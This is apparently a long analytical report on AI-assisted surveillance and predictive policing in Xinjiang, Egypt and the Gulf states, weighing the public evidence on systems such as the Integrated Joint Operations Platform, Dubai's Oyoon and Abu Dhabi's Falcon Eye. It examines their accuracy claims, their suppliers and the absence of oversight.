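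At a police conference in March 2023, officials showed reporters software that identifies where thieves might strike next. They said it was 68 per cent accurate, double the rate of an older model, according to Deccan Herald. Engineers from Dubai built it. The newspaper's article does not mention SAS, so it is unclear what became of the 2019 agreement.

The officials did not say what they had counted. The figure has at least three possible meanings, and software with no forecasting skill could do well on each of them:

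| What "68 per cent accurate" might mean | How to score well without skill |
|---|---|
| A theft happened in 68 per cent of the areas the software flagged | Flag large areas, or flag them for a whole week |
| 68 per cent of all thefts happened in flagged areas | Flag most of the city |
| 68 per cent of the software's yes-or-no answers were right | Always answer "no theft"; if one area in 100 has a theft, this is right 99 per cent of the time |

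The second meaning could describe a very good system. If the software flagged 5 per cent of the city and 68 per cent of thefts happened there, it would perform nearly 14 times better than chance. The PredPol forecasts for Plainfield covered small areas for short periods, which partly explains why so few came true and why the two figures are not comparable.

Doubling an older model's score does not show that the software predicts theft well, because outsiders do not know how good the older model was. The engineers could also have doubled the score by flagging larger areas. To make a useful claim, they would need to state the size of the areas, the period each forecast covers and the types of theft, and compare the forecasts with a map of last year's thefts. They would also need to show that the records used to check the forecasts did not come from patrols the software had sent.

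Dubai's police also score people. Deccan Herald reports that an algorithm used accident records to pick out about 4,000 of the most dangerous drivers, who would receive text messages telling them to drive carefully. Nationality is one of the algorithm's inputs. A text message is a mild consequence, but the police could use the same method to choose whom to visit.

In May 2025 the UAE's Federal Public Prosecution announced that it would use AI to find patterns that point to potential crime, so that authorities could intervene early. Prosecutors would help design the algorithms to avoid bias. "We will sit with the developers ourselves," an official named Al Zaabi said, according to Unlock Blockchain. Dubai has a separate prosecution service, so the plan may not affect the theft software.

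Prosecutors could spot unlawful criteria that engineers might miss and keep them out of a model. But they would later have to judge cases that their own tool had produced, and would have little reason to look for its mistakes. Defendants may be unable to look for them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) found no law on the use of AI in criminal proceedings as of March 2026, and no public rule on whether defendants and their lawyers would learn that prosecutors had used it. In October 2026, Dubai's police listed "proactive security sensing" among their AI plans for 2040, according to Emirates 24|7's *Dubai Police outline 10 emerging AI opportunities to shape policing by 2040* (2026).

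### How researchers took apart Xinjiang's platform

Outsiders know far more about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a person-based system in Xinjiang, where courts are no more willing to restrain the police than in the Gulf. Its origins go back to riots in 2009 that killed nearly 200 people. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told Kang that officials believed the police had missed the danger signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs whom the state considered separatists, terrorists or religious extremists. The region's databases were not connected at the time, so the government set out to merge records from banks, railways and phone companies. It also wanted information on suspects' relatives going back three generations.

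The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the finished platform from the regional police's procurement notices. It then obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, but they rebuilt many of the app's screens from its source code, including the menus that officials would see. A person who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

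This method showed what officials had to record and which cases the platform sent them. It could not show the central system, so the researchers could not tell exactly how the platform ranked people. They mostly saw simple "if *a*, then *b*" rules.

The rules covered a lot of ordinary behaviour. The platform alerted officials when it lost track of a phone, or when someone used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "for too long", left their registered area or bought petrol for a car registered to someone else. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. It classed people as problematic if they were related to someone who had a new phone number or whom the platform was already monitoring.

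For an alert about electricity, the official could select "renovation", "farmer" or new appliances as the explanation, or record that there was none, and then decided whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the app gave one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

Experts disagree about how much of this was artificial intelligence. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a US defence contractor's intelligence specialist who called the platform a "cybernetic brain". Yang (2019), writing in the *Financial Times*, thought AI mainly helped feed data into it, for example through face recognition cameras. Yang's simpler account fits the app's code better. The distinction matters for oversight because a law that covered only AI might miss hand-written rules that do as much harm.

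### What followed for the people it flagged

In 2019 ICIJ published secret bulletins about the platform that local officials had received in June 2017. The Chinese government called them fabricated, but specialists in Chinese official documents judged them authentic. One covers about a week in southern Xinjiang, where the platform had listed 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and criminally detained 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they put 2,096 under surveillance and could not yet detain another 5,508. So officials had detained two thirds of the people on the list and apparently intended to detain most of the rest.

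Officials were supposed to check each case, but few of those checks seem to have cleared anyone. An official told Human Rights Watch (2020) that local areas had arrest quotas, and that officials detained people at random to meet them, including drunks and people they considered lazy. Later, when there were too many checks to manage, they asked leading questions and filled in harmless answers. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. Human review does little to correct a system if the reviewers have quotas to meet and can get into trouble for leniency.

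The same report analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from the prefecture of Aksu, which gives a short reason for each detention. The researchers checked it in several ways, and Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on it as close relatives. The reasons include studying the Quran without permission, using a file-sharing app called Zapya, repeatedly switching off a phone and being born after the 1980s. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions but did not accuse anyone in that group of violence. Most people in that group were on the list because of a relative.

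One woman, whom the researchers call Ms T, was detained for "links to sensitive countries". The list records four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second, and when the researchers called that number, her sister answered.

Another bulletin shows how poorly such rules separate dangerous people from everyone else. The Irish Times reports that officials counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users of the app Zapya and said 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. By the government's own count, a rule that treated using the app as suspicious would flag more than 58,000 other people for each person who had joined such an organisation.

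Phone searches had a similar record. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that police in the regional capital, Urumqi, searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times in nine months of 2017 and 2018, looking for some 50,000 files on a master list. Gizmodo reported that of around 1,000 flagged files the researchers examined, 57 per cent were common religious material and 4 per cent called for violence.

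China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in these detentions. Police and other officials made the decisions on their own. People had no formal way to learn what data the platform held about them or to have it corrected. A man named Alim, released from detention as innocent, told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall a week later. Officers advised him to avoid public places.

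The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that the Communist Party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission was managing predictive policing in Xinjiang, according to The Japan Times (2021). Elsewhere in China, the commission coordinates the whole law and order system. The body running the platform was therefore also the one that might have received complaints about the police, which helps to explain why no other institution stepped in.

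The Chinese government credits its measures in Xinjiang with ending terrorist attacks there, and in 2019 it told ICIJ's partners that there had been none for three years. No outsider can test how much the platform contributed, because the government controls information about violence in the region and was detaining so many people that the software's effect could not be separated from that of the detentions.

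By 2018 and 2019 officials were also consulting the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and welfare programmes, and to choose workers for labour transfer schemes. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned company that built the platform, won a contract worth about 43 million dollars for a similar system in Yinchuan, according to a January 2020 procurement document found by Human Rights Watch. Yinchuan is the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim population. The United States has since restricted exports to several Chinese vendors active in Xinjiang.

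China said in 2019 that people in the camps had "completed" their training, and many visible camps have since closed. *The Uyghur Reader*, a digest by the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, says the wider system of control remains. It is unclear how the platform works today, because the leaked lists, bulletins and app code all date from 2019 or earlier.

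## What Egypt has deployed

There is much less public evidence on Egypt than on Xinjiang. It consists mainly of a US company's press release, two government videos and the launch announcements of identity apps. These sources show that the state has large camera networks, control rooms and face recognition software, but they reveal far less about whether the police run that software on those cameras.

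| System | Purpose | Supplier | Operator | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in the new capital | Public safety and traffic | Honeywell, with MTI | The city's developer signed the contract; it is unclear which officials watch the video | Contract in 2019, cameras running by 2023 | Strong for the cameras; none for face recognition |
| National emergency network | Faster emergency response | Huawei, by one analysis | Unclear | Opened in 2022 | Strong that it exists, moderate for Huawei |
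| Security Operations Center | One control room for several security services | Undisclosed | Interior Ministry | Presented in a 2025 film | Strong that it exists; only the ministry's word for what it can do |
| Face recognition at an army institute | Unknown | Reportedly Yitu | Armed forces | Seen in 2019 footage | Weak; nobody has confirmed that the army adopted it |
| MOIEG-PASS app | Access to online services | Egyptian engineers, according to the ministry | Interior Ministry | Pilot from February 2026 | Strong |
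| Face checks for mobile lines | Proof of who holds a line | CyShield and others | Mobile operators, with the telecoms regulator and the civil registry | Trial from August 2026 | Strong |

This list is probably incomplete. The Interior Ministry presented its operations centre to the public only after the building had been built, and it may have other systems it has never announced.

### Cameras in the new capital

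Egypt is building a new seat of government in the desert, about 45 kilometres east of Cairo. The army and the Housing Ministry own its developer, the Administrative Capital for Urban Development. In February 2019 the developer hired the US technology company Honeywell and its partner MTI to install security systems for the first phase of the city. A general signed for the developer, and the US chargé d'affaires attended the signing.

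In a press release carried by the business news site Zawya, Honeywell promised a command centre that would receive video from more than 6,000 cameras and coordinate security units, city police and ambulances. Software would monitor crowds and traffic, detect thefts, "observe suspicious people or objects" and set off alarms in emergencies. Enterprise's *Honeywell signs agreement with Egypt to develop NAC security system* (2019) puts the contract at 31 million dollars, a figure the developer's spokesman gave the Egyptian press. If that includes the command centre, it comes to about 5,200 dollars per camera.

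The release does not mention face recognition, and Honeywell did not explain what would make a person suspicious. The software might look for someone who climbs a fence or walks away from a bag, which would not require identifying the person. But the cameras send digital video over a network, so whoever runs the command centre could later apply different software to the same video. How well face recognition worked would depend on the images, since a camera high enough to watch a junction may show faces too small to compare reliably. An inspector could find out whether the centre uses face recognition by checking its software and what it stores.

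In 2021, Reuters' *From creaking Cairo, Egypt plans high-tech leap with new capital* described a camera network that would watch every street and track pedestrians and vehicles. Following one pedestrian from camera to camera goes further than monitoring crowds, because the software has to recognise the same person again, by face or at least by clothing. Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that the cameras were running by 2023, when the first residents and officials were moving in. Honeywell had said that government officials could watch live video from the command centre, but had not said which officials. Context found that the company had issued no update on the project since 2019, and neither Honeywell's regional president nor the developer's chairman answered its questions.

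The future residents Context interviewed disagreed about the cameras. Ahmed Ibrahim, a software engineer who had bought a flat there, saw nothing wrong with them and said he trusted the government. Heba Ahmed, who was planning to move there with her family, said such systems were common around the world but worrying in a country with Egypt's record of repression.

### The emergency network and its Huawei equipment

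In 2022 President al-Sisi opened the main control centre of the National Network for Emergency and Public Safety, which is meant to unify communications and data across government bodies. The official aim is to shorten emergency response times and help agencies work together.

The evidence on its equipment comes from *Inside the Surveillance Apparatus* (2026), by Hossam el-Hamalawy, an Egyptian journalist and critic of the government, and M_Osint, the pen name of a researcher who works from open sources such as official footage and satellite images. They report that the network runs on Huawei infrastructure and uses Holosens iClient, one of the Chinese company's video surveillance products. They illustrate this with screenshots from the presidency's own video of the opening, and add that Huawei was reportedly the only company with a representative at the ceremony.

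This is decent evidence, because the presidency had no reason to show a foreign product that it did not use. But it comes from a single analysis that nobody else appears to have confirmed. If the analysis is right, the network handles camera video as well as emergency calls. It would still be unclear which cameras are connected, and whether anyone has switched on the face search that such a video platform may offer.

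### The Security Operations Center and "Hidden World"

In 2025 Egypt's Interior Ministry, which runs the police, released "Hidden World", a promotional film about the dangers of internet crime. The film introduced the ministry's Security Operations Center, a command centre where one software platform serves several security services. According to the film, the centre uses artificial intelligence to analyse data from thousands of cameras across the country. El-Hamalawy and M_Osint located the building on satellite images, which suggest that it was finished in late 2024.

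They also worked out from the footage how the room is staffed. Officers sit in twelve groups of six, with three supervisors and one commander, for a total of 76 people per shift. Even if the centre received video from only as many cameras as the new capital has, each of the 72 officers would have more than 80 to follow. So either software selects what the officers see, or they mostly review recordings after something has happened.

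According to one scene in the film, face recognition helped to solve a criminal case linked to the dark web. El-Hamalawy and M_Osint read this as the ministry's first official acknowledgement that it uses face recognition. They note that several scenes appear to show face searches, but that the film gives no technical details or legal basis for them.

Their reading seems fair, but the scene shows a case being solved after the event, which suggests a retrospective search. It does not show that the centre searches live video for people on a watchlist. The screens could also be mock-ups, since this is a promotional film. The film is good evidence that the ministry wants Egyptians to believe it can identify them by their faces, fair evidence that the ministry has the software, and no evidence of how accurate the software is.

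The ministry has not disclosed who supplied the centre. El-Hamalawy and M_Osint infer that it probably runs on Huawei equipment, because the emergency network does. Two national control rooms that need to share video are easier to connect if they use the same products, but the Egyptian state buys from several suppliers. It chose Honeywell for the new capital, and the ministry credits Egyptian engineers with the face recognition in its own app. The Huawei link is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

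A different Chinese company may have supplied the army. In 2019 Mohamed Zaki, then defence minister, visited the Armed Forces Information Systems Institute, and the ministry's footage showed a face recognition system. El-Hamalawy and M_Osint report that it came from Yitu Technology. No official has confirmed whether the army went on to use the system, and it could easily have been a trial.

### Identity apps and the database behind them

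The Interior Ministry's civil registry issues Egypt's national identity cards, so the ministry has held photographs of most adults for years. The new apps add, or could add, newer pictures to that collection, and they tie each face to a working phone number.

Ahram Online's *Egypt launches biometric verification app for government online services* (2026) reports that the Interior Ministry announced the first of these tools, MOIEG-PASS, on 14 February 2026. The ministry called it the first unified national platform of its kind and said it would protect personal data and online transactions. To register, users enter a phone number and identity details, then scan their identity card and face. Cairo Scene's *Ministry of Interior Launches Biometric App for Online Services* (2026) notes that the ministry did not specify which services would require the app. The ministry's website already offers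 birth and death certificates, traffic inquiries and appointments at traffic offices.

The app compares a new picture only with the one on file for the person the user claims to be, so unlike a police search, it cannot find a stranger in a crowd. With a false match rate of one in a million, an impostor who tried once would have a one in a million chance of getting in, however many people had enrolled. But the stored pictures can also be used for police searches, and in Egypt the ministry that holds them also runs the police.

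MOIEG-PASS began as a pilot for Android phones only. Biometric Update's *Egypt pilots selfie biometrics to streamline access to digital govt services* describes it as covering selected services.

Face checks for mobile lines came next, after Egyptians discovered that lines they knew nothing about had been registered in their names. The telecoms regulator had received 4,000 complaints by 10 August 2026, its spokesman Mohamed Ibrahim said in a television interview reported by the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026). The regulator referred violations to prosecutors and promised to speed up face checks through the operators' apps. Egypt Independent's *Egypt to introduce biometric verification to address misuse of SIM cards* (2026) reports that it also ordered the four operators to text the holders of existing lines, telling them to visit a branch and sign a new contract in the name of the person who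 actually holds the line. Anyone who missed the deadline would lose the line permanently.

Veto reported that the system went live as a trial on 25 August. The regulator had built it with the state's IT industry agency, licensed electronic signature companies and CyShield, a digital product developer. Each operator was to switch it on when technically ready. Customers can then prove their identity and sign a contract on a phone, without going to a branch. The announcement stressed that the technology was developed in Egypt, which also means that a foreign government would have less opportunity to block it than imported software.

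The scandal can only be part of the reason for the system. Youm7 (2026), another Egyptian newspaper, reported that Mahmoud Badawy, an assistant to the communications minister, told a press conference on 26 August that the system had taken about two years to build. Work must therefore have started around the middle of 2024, long before the regulator announced its response to the complaints. Badawy also said that the designers had left room for more services in other sectors. Veto's report on the launch describes the system, along with a data-sharing platform set up with the civil registry, as the core of a national digital identity. The scandal probably brought the launch forward and made it easier to justify.

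The regulator's head called the face check optional, according to a Youm7 headline, which seems true in that customers can still go to a branch. Egypt Independent describes the new contract, not the face check, as compulsory. On 19 October Youm7 was explaining how to use the checks through the operators' apps, so the service had at least lasted beyond its first weeks. The launch announcements set no enrolment target, so it is hard to judge how quickly either system is meant to spread.

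The checks address a real harm, since the police may go after the wrong person when a criminal uses a line registered in someone else's name. By correcting false registrations, they also make phone records more useful to the police. Once each line belongs to a verified person, an officer who has identified a face can look up that person's phone number with much more confidence and ask the operator where the phone has been. The announcement, as Veto reported it, promised strict data protection but did not say whether the system keeps customers' selfies. In August, Amira al-Adly, a member of parliament, asked what the face data was for and who would control it, according to Egypt Independent's *MP raises concerns over Egyptian state collecting facial recognition data* (2026).

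The central bank has its own database. Its identity system for banking, Haweya, combines face and fingerprint data with digital signatures, according to Biometric Update's *Egypt rolls out digital ID platform to scale up financial inclusion*. People register their biometric data once and can then use the profile for other services. The bank expects an app to eventually let them open accounts from home.

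### The government's case

Officials have said that the cameras in the new capital will detect crime and make the city safer. They have also said that Egyptian law and international standards will protect the data, although the country's data protection law exempts certain security bodies from full compliance. They promise that the emergency network will bring faster responses and that the identity apps will make transactions safer. Egypt also has reason to fear terrorism and to want to find suspects quickly. In November 2017, gunmen killed more than 300 people at a mosque in northern Sinai.

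None of this is unreasonable, but neither Honeywell's release nor the officials' case, as Context reports it, includes a figure for crimes solved or prevented. Nobody lived in the new capital before the cameras arrived, so there is no earlier crime rate to compare with. The best substitute would be a comparison with another new Egyptian town that has no such network. The claim about emergency response would be much easier to test, because dispatch centres normally log when a call comes in and when help arrives. The government could publish those times for the years before and after 2022.

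One arrest that the police credit to artificial intelligence shows how modest its role can be. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, drawing on Sky News Arabia, describes a gang that sold drugs to university students in two new cities near Cairo. Buyers paid through electronic wallets and received a photograph and the coordinates of the hiding place. Police posed as a buyer, and the photograph the seller sent them showed a reflection of him and his car. An officer put it into an AI program, which gave two possible matches for the car, an Audi A3 and a Peugeot 207. Officers then went through camera footage, found a black Audi that had been in the area and arrested its driver.

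The program, which matched a car rather than a face, narrowed the search to two models from different manufacturers. The rest of the investigation relied on an undercover purchase, the seller's mistake and officers checking the footage. A security source also told Sky News Arabia that the police had used AI to monitor apps on the gang's protected phones. That would be a far more intrusive tool, but the source did not explain how it worked. An AI specialist quoted in the same article said that such methods had recently led to a considerable number of arrests for drugs and theft, but gave no figure.

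Descriptions of the two best-known systems do not include forecasting software. The functions Honeywell lists deal with events as they happen, and el-Hamalawy and M_Osint mention no forecasts in their account of the film. If the police use predictive tools, the centre that already combines data from several services would be the obvious place for them.

### Evidence of political use

El-Hamalawy and M_Osint wrote in January 2026 that there was "no conclusive public evidence" that the state had used face recognition directly for political repression. Their judgement deserves some weight because el-Hamalawy opposes the government and would have good reason to publish such evidence if he had it.

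This is still weak reassurance, because a protester arrested a week after a march would seldom know whether a camera had led the police to them. Egyptian police were also arresting critics long before they had this software, so even if they now use it against activists, outsiders might not notice a change in the number of arrests.

The critics whom Context interviewed mostly warn about what the cameras make possible. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights group, said they give the authorities an "unparalleled ability to police public spaces" and to crack down on protest. Tony Roberts, a researcher at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, went further and said that the state jails and tortures journalists and opposition figures and uses surveillance information against them. He was talking about surveillance in general, which can include phone and internet monitoring, and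 did not link his claim to the cameras. Participants in the UN climate summit that Egypt hosted in 2022 complained that its official mobile app was spying on them.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the system, such as a case file in which the police cite a face match against a protester, or a leaked watchlist with the reasons for each entry, like the list of detainees leaked from Aksu. Testimony from an officer who had worked in the operations centre would be weaker, but it could establish whether the centre searches live video.

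## What the Gulf states have deployed

Police forces and ministries in the Gulf publicize their systems far more readily than Egypt's Interior Ministry does. They exhibit the systems at trade fairs and police summits and announce arrests they credit to them. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about which systems exist but little about how well they work.

### Dubai's Oyoon

Dubai's police were matching faces years before they had a citywide system. In 2010 their commander, Dhahi Khalfan Tamim, said 160 patrol cars already had cameras that sent pictures of people to the operations room to be compared with photographs of suspects, according to Emirates 24|7. Another 120 cars were to get the cameras, which could also issue a warning about anyone who passed the same place more than once.

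In January 2018 Dubai's police launched Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", to connect cameras belonging to many government bodies. Video from the Metro, roads and tourist sites goes to a command centre, where software looks for wanted people and vehicles. In The National's *Cameras with facial recognition software will identify wrongdoers in Dubai*, a senior officer promised that someone trying to steal would hear a voice message saying that the police were watching.

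A committee oversees Dubai's Oyoon surveillance program. According to Al Defaiya's *Dubai Police Launches “Oyoon” Surveillance Program* (2018), its members include the State Security Agency, the telecoms regulator and property developers such as Nakheel. A police general said the committee would also set standards for every CCTV camera in the emirate, so the bodies that use the cameras would also write the rules for them.

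BuzzFeed News reviewed hundreds of procurement and regulatory documents in 2019 and found that private video systems in Dubai must connect to a platform called VideoGuard, which gives the police access. Police may therefore see hotel guests through the hotel's own cameras.

The same documents show that the police had sought face and voice recognition since 2016, including NEC software that matches faces from crime scene video with stored pictures. Hikvision had supplied thousands of cameras, and the Hong Kong company SenseTime was negotiating with the city's "smart city" authority. Tenders show only what the police wanted to buy, and the police did not answer questions about what they had installed. The reporters identified one district with face recognition cameras, Al Muraqqabat.

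The best-known result is a claim by First Lieutenant Ali Al Shehi, made at a police symposium, that the cameras helped to arrest 319 suspects in 2018 through face recognition (Gulf News, *How Dubai's AI cameras helped arrest 319 suspects last year*, 2019). He also said that officers could upload a photograph of a suspect and follow that person around the city. He did not say how many false alerts there were or what the suspects were wanted for, and nobody can tell how many the police would have caught without the cameras.

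Even if Dubai's figure is accurate, it amounts to less than one arrest a day from thousands of cameras, whereas London's police made 173 arrests in 24 operations in Croydon. The most likely explanation for the low number is that few of Dubai's cameras ran face recognition in 2018, though the city may also have had fewer wanted people on its streets.

The size of the network is uncertain. Writers often say Oyoon has 5,000 cameras, but Al Shehi said there were 5,000 in the Metro alone and thousands more elsewhere. Gulf Business (2021) reported that Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said in July 2021 that more than 300,000 cameras monitored the city. That total probably includes private cameras, and it is not a count of the cameras that feed face recognition.

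### Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, has its own system, Falcon Eye, which its Monitoring and Control Centre launched in July 2016. The police commander chaired the centre's board. The official statement, Zawya's *For a Safe Society and a Sustainable Economy* (2016), lists thousands of street cameras and thousands more at important buildings, all linked to software that sends warnings to the relevant agency. Most of the uses it describes are mundane, such as detecting illegal parking, driving on the hard shoulder and litter.

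The operator's description of Falcon Eye also lists "human assemblies in non-dedicated areas" among the things the system would monitor. In a state that does not tolerate street protest, that could include demonstrations as well as picnics. This is unusually good evidence of the system's purpose, because the operator published it and had no reason to invent it. It does not show that the police have ever used Falcon Eye to break up a gathering.

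More is known about the suppliers of Falcon Eye than about those of most systems in the region:

- AGT, a Swiss-based company owned by the Israeli businessman Mati Kochavi, won the 600-million-dollar contract to install it in 2011, according to Middle East Eye's *Abu Dhabi announces launch of Israeli-installed mass surveillance system*. The UAE and Israel had no diplomatic relations then, and the authorities did not mention the company at the launch.
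- FLIR, a US maker of cameras and video software, advertises that its software manages the video. It describes more than 45,000 sensors across the emirate, some of them with face recognition, and an engineer of its own working on site.
- Cisco, another US company, provided data centre equipment, according to Computer Weekly's *ADMCC monitors Abu Dhabi with Cisco technology* (2017).

FLIR's on-site engineer matters for oversight because a vendor with staff in the building is much more likely to learn how the customer uses its product.

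A person close to the project told Middle East Eye that the system would monitor everyone from the time they left home until they returned. The operator has announced nothing close to this. Cameras could do it only if the software recognised nearly every passer-by, and neither the launch statement nor FLIR's account includes an error rate.

In July 2025 Abu Dhabi's police agreed to develop further tools with the AI company Presight, including software agents, a "digital investigator" and predictive analytics (Presight, 2025). The announcement is evidence only of a plan, and it does not specify which data the tools would use.

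### Robots, and software that looks for "misleading" posts

In September 2026 Dubai's police announced that they had deployed 36 robots. *Dubai Police deploys 36 robots as AI expands across operations* (Borbon, 2026) identifies them as robotic process automation (RPA), software that carries out repetitive office tasks.

At the World Police Summit in November 2026, Dubai Police showed the DPR2, a driverless electric vehicle developed with Micropolis. Ali (2026) reports in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* that it recognises faces and number plates and can detect street fights, thefts and people carrying blades. When it does, it alerts the operations room, and officers decide what to do. The police want to use it mainly in residential neighbourhoods.

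A robot of this kind moves among pedestrians, so it could get better pictures than a camera on a tall pole. But the police gave no test results, and detecting a theft from video is much harder than reading a number plate. The police had shown a self-driving patrol with face recognition at a trade fair in October 2023, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Police Boost Residential Security with Self-Driving Patrols* (2023). Three years later they presented an upgraded model at another exhibition, so it is unclear how much time any of these vehicles has spent on the street.

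At the same summit, Mohammed Saeed Al Shehhi, the head of the National Media Authority, described how the UAE had monitored social media during Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026. *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* (Ali, 2026) reports his statement that AI had found misleading posts aimed at the country's reputation. The software analysed large volumes of content and looked for signs of coordinated campaigns, while people remained responsible for checking and deciding. The authority is now building a single monitoring platform with early warnings.

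The word "misleading" is a problem because the authorities acted against genuine footage as well as fabricated material, such as AI-generated videos of explosions. The Week's *Why 19 Indians were arrested in UAE amid Middle East tensions* (2026) describes a crackdown on both fake videos and unauthorised recordings of real missile interceptions. All six Gulf states banned filming, sharing or commenting on footage of the attacks, according to *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), by the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group. Under such rules, software that flags a true video is working as intended, so checking whether flagged posts were false does not measure its accuracy.

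Some of this had a reasonable motive, since footage of an impact can show an attacker what it hit. Still, Abu Dhabi's police alone announced 375 arrests in April, according to The National's *US and Iran agree to conditional ceasefire* (2026). The newspaper could not establish whether that figure included 109 arrests announced in March. Al Shehhi did not link the software to any arrest, and the police could have found many of the posts through public accounts or tips.

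### Saudi Arabia and the Hajj

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a state body founded in 2019, promotes AI and builds systems for the government. With the Interior Ministry, it developed Baseer, which analyses crowds, and Sawaher, which connects security cameras to monitoring rooms. Both are used at the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, which brings up to two million people into a small area for less than a week.

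The case for crowd analysis is strong because thousands of pilgrims died in crushes in 1990 and 2015 (DW, *High-tech Hajj*, 2025). Baseer estimates how many people are in each part of the Grand Mosque, including the area where pilgrims circle the Kaaba, and shows officials where it is becoming too crowded, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi AI Platform Baseer Boosts Crowd, Security Control During Hajj*. Field commanders can then hold people back or send them another way. Sawaher also measures crowd density on the approach roads.

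None of this requires the software to know who anybody is. A count of people per square metre is enough to prevent a crush.

The Saudi authorities also need to identify people so that they can keep out those without a permit. SDAIA registered pilgrims before they travelled, at 12 airports in eight countries in 2025 and at 17 ports of departure in ten countries in 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Expands Use of AI to Serve Hajj Pilgrims* describes a new mobile device that takes a pilgrim's biometrics and facial image and reads the passport within 40 seconds. The Interior Ministry's platform, Tasreeh, issues the permit, which pilgrims can display in a phone app. Officials then check people at posts around Mecca, using technology provided by SDAIA.

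DW reported that Saudi authorities would use drones, AI and face recognition to admit only permit holders to the 2025 Hajj. According to The Express Tribune's *Saudi Arabia deploys drones, AI to enhance security during Haj* (2026), the Saudi newspaper Okaz described drones that tracked people trying to slip in, alongside crowd prediction and face recognition, in 2026. SDAIA officials did not mention face recognition when they described Baseer and Sawaher. Crowd monitoring and identity checks share cameras, monitoring rooms and an operator, but it is not established that the crowd software itself identifies anyone.

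A system that checks permits by face raises an alert when a face does not match, the opposite of a watchlist system. If the software compared each passer-by with 1.8 million permit holders, about the hajj attendance in 2024, and failed to recognise 1 per cent of those permit holders, it would wrongly flag 18,000 legitimate pilgrims. With a false match rate of one in 10 million, a person without a permit would have about a one in six chance of matching some permit holder and getting through. A checkpoint can avoid most of these errors by comparing each face only with the picture on that pilgrim's record.

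Officials can argue that keeping out pilgrims without permits also saves lives. More than 1,300 pilgrims died in extreme heat in 2024, most of them without permits and therefore without access to air-conditioned shelter. But the state decides who may use the shelters and could have opened them to everyone. Face recognition might even increase the danger if people without permits avoid water and medical posts for fear of cameras.

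The SDAIA officials gave no figures for crushes averted or people turned away, so there are no published results by which to judge either function. Pilgrims have little means of asking questions. Zeinab Ismail of SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, told DW that anyone who refuses the technology may not perform the pilgrimage. When DW emailed SDAIA and the national data office to ask how long they keep pilgrims' data, two emails went unanswered and another bounced because the mailbox was full. Data retention is a practical concern because security experts found data from the official pilgrimage app for sale in 2023.

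Outside the Hajj, Riyadh's municipality has put more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf*. The state alone decides what counts as unsafe or irregular.

### Kuwait, and three states with less to compare

Kuwait's Interior Ministry has put AI cameras at the international airport, at the gates of important facilities and in large shopping centres, and plans to cover the whole country. Officials told the newspaper Al-Rai that the cameras alert the operations room when they detect a wanted person, according to The Times Kuwait's *Interior Ministry expands AI security network to track and apprehend wanted criminals*. The ministry holds data on citizens, residents and visitors.

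One official said that the cameras identify people by their irises. This is plausible at a gate, where people stand close to the camera, but much less so across a shopping centre. According to The Times Kuwait, the ministry says its patrol cars use face and number plate recognition, with a mobile fingerprint scanner to confirm identities. The scanner is a useful safeguard because it can correct a false face match within moments, provided officers use it before making an arrest.

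The ministry says the cameras find "several" wanted people a day, but it gave no exact count and no number of false alerts. Three a day would be about 1,100 a year, more than three times the number Dubai claimed for 2018. The ministry also says smart patrols look only for people wanted on security or criminal grounds and do not record general violations.

In March 2026 Kuwait announced plans for four-legged robots on wheels that would patrol shopping centres and car parks and connect directly to the ministry's face recognition system. The US International Trade Administration is helping to find suppliers, and its *Kuwait AI-Powered Robotics Initiative for Public Safety* (2026) lists face recognition platforms for police among the opportunities for US exporters. The 12 million dollar budget also covers firefighting robots.

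Qatar's best-known system is the command centre in Doha from which officials watched all eight stadiums during the 2022 football World Cup. The centre shows what Qatar could build for a tournament, but not what its police kept running afterwards. The camera systems of Bahrain and Oman need separate study. Their absence from the table below does not mean that police there have fewer cameras.

The Gulf states can also share data with each other. Kuwait recently approved a Gulf security agreement, signed in 2012, that obliges the six states to exchange personal data on citizens and residents in matters handled by interior ministries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. How much they exchange depends on each state's laws, which the agreement must follow. Police in Riyadh or Manama could still be interested in someone Kuwait's cameras identify.

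| System | Operator | Suppliers | Source of stored faces | Stated purpose | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyoon, Dubai | Dubai Police, with State Security and others | Hikvision cameras; police also sought NEC software | Photographs uploaded by police; other sources unconfirmed | Less crime, fewer accidents | 319 arrests in 2018 |
| Falcon Eye, Abu Dhabi | Monitoring and Control Centre | AGT, FLIR, Cisco | Undisclosed | Traffic, security, public order | No arrest count at launch |
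| Baseer and Sawaher, Saudi Arabia | SDAIA and Interior Ministry | Developed by the operators | Pilgrims' biometrics are available; their use by these platforms is unconfirmed | Crowd safety and security | No figures from SDAIA's officials |
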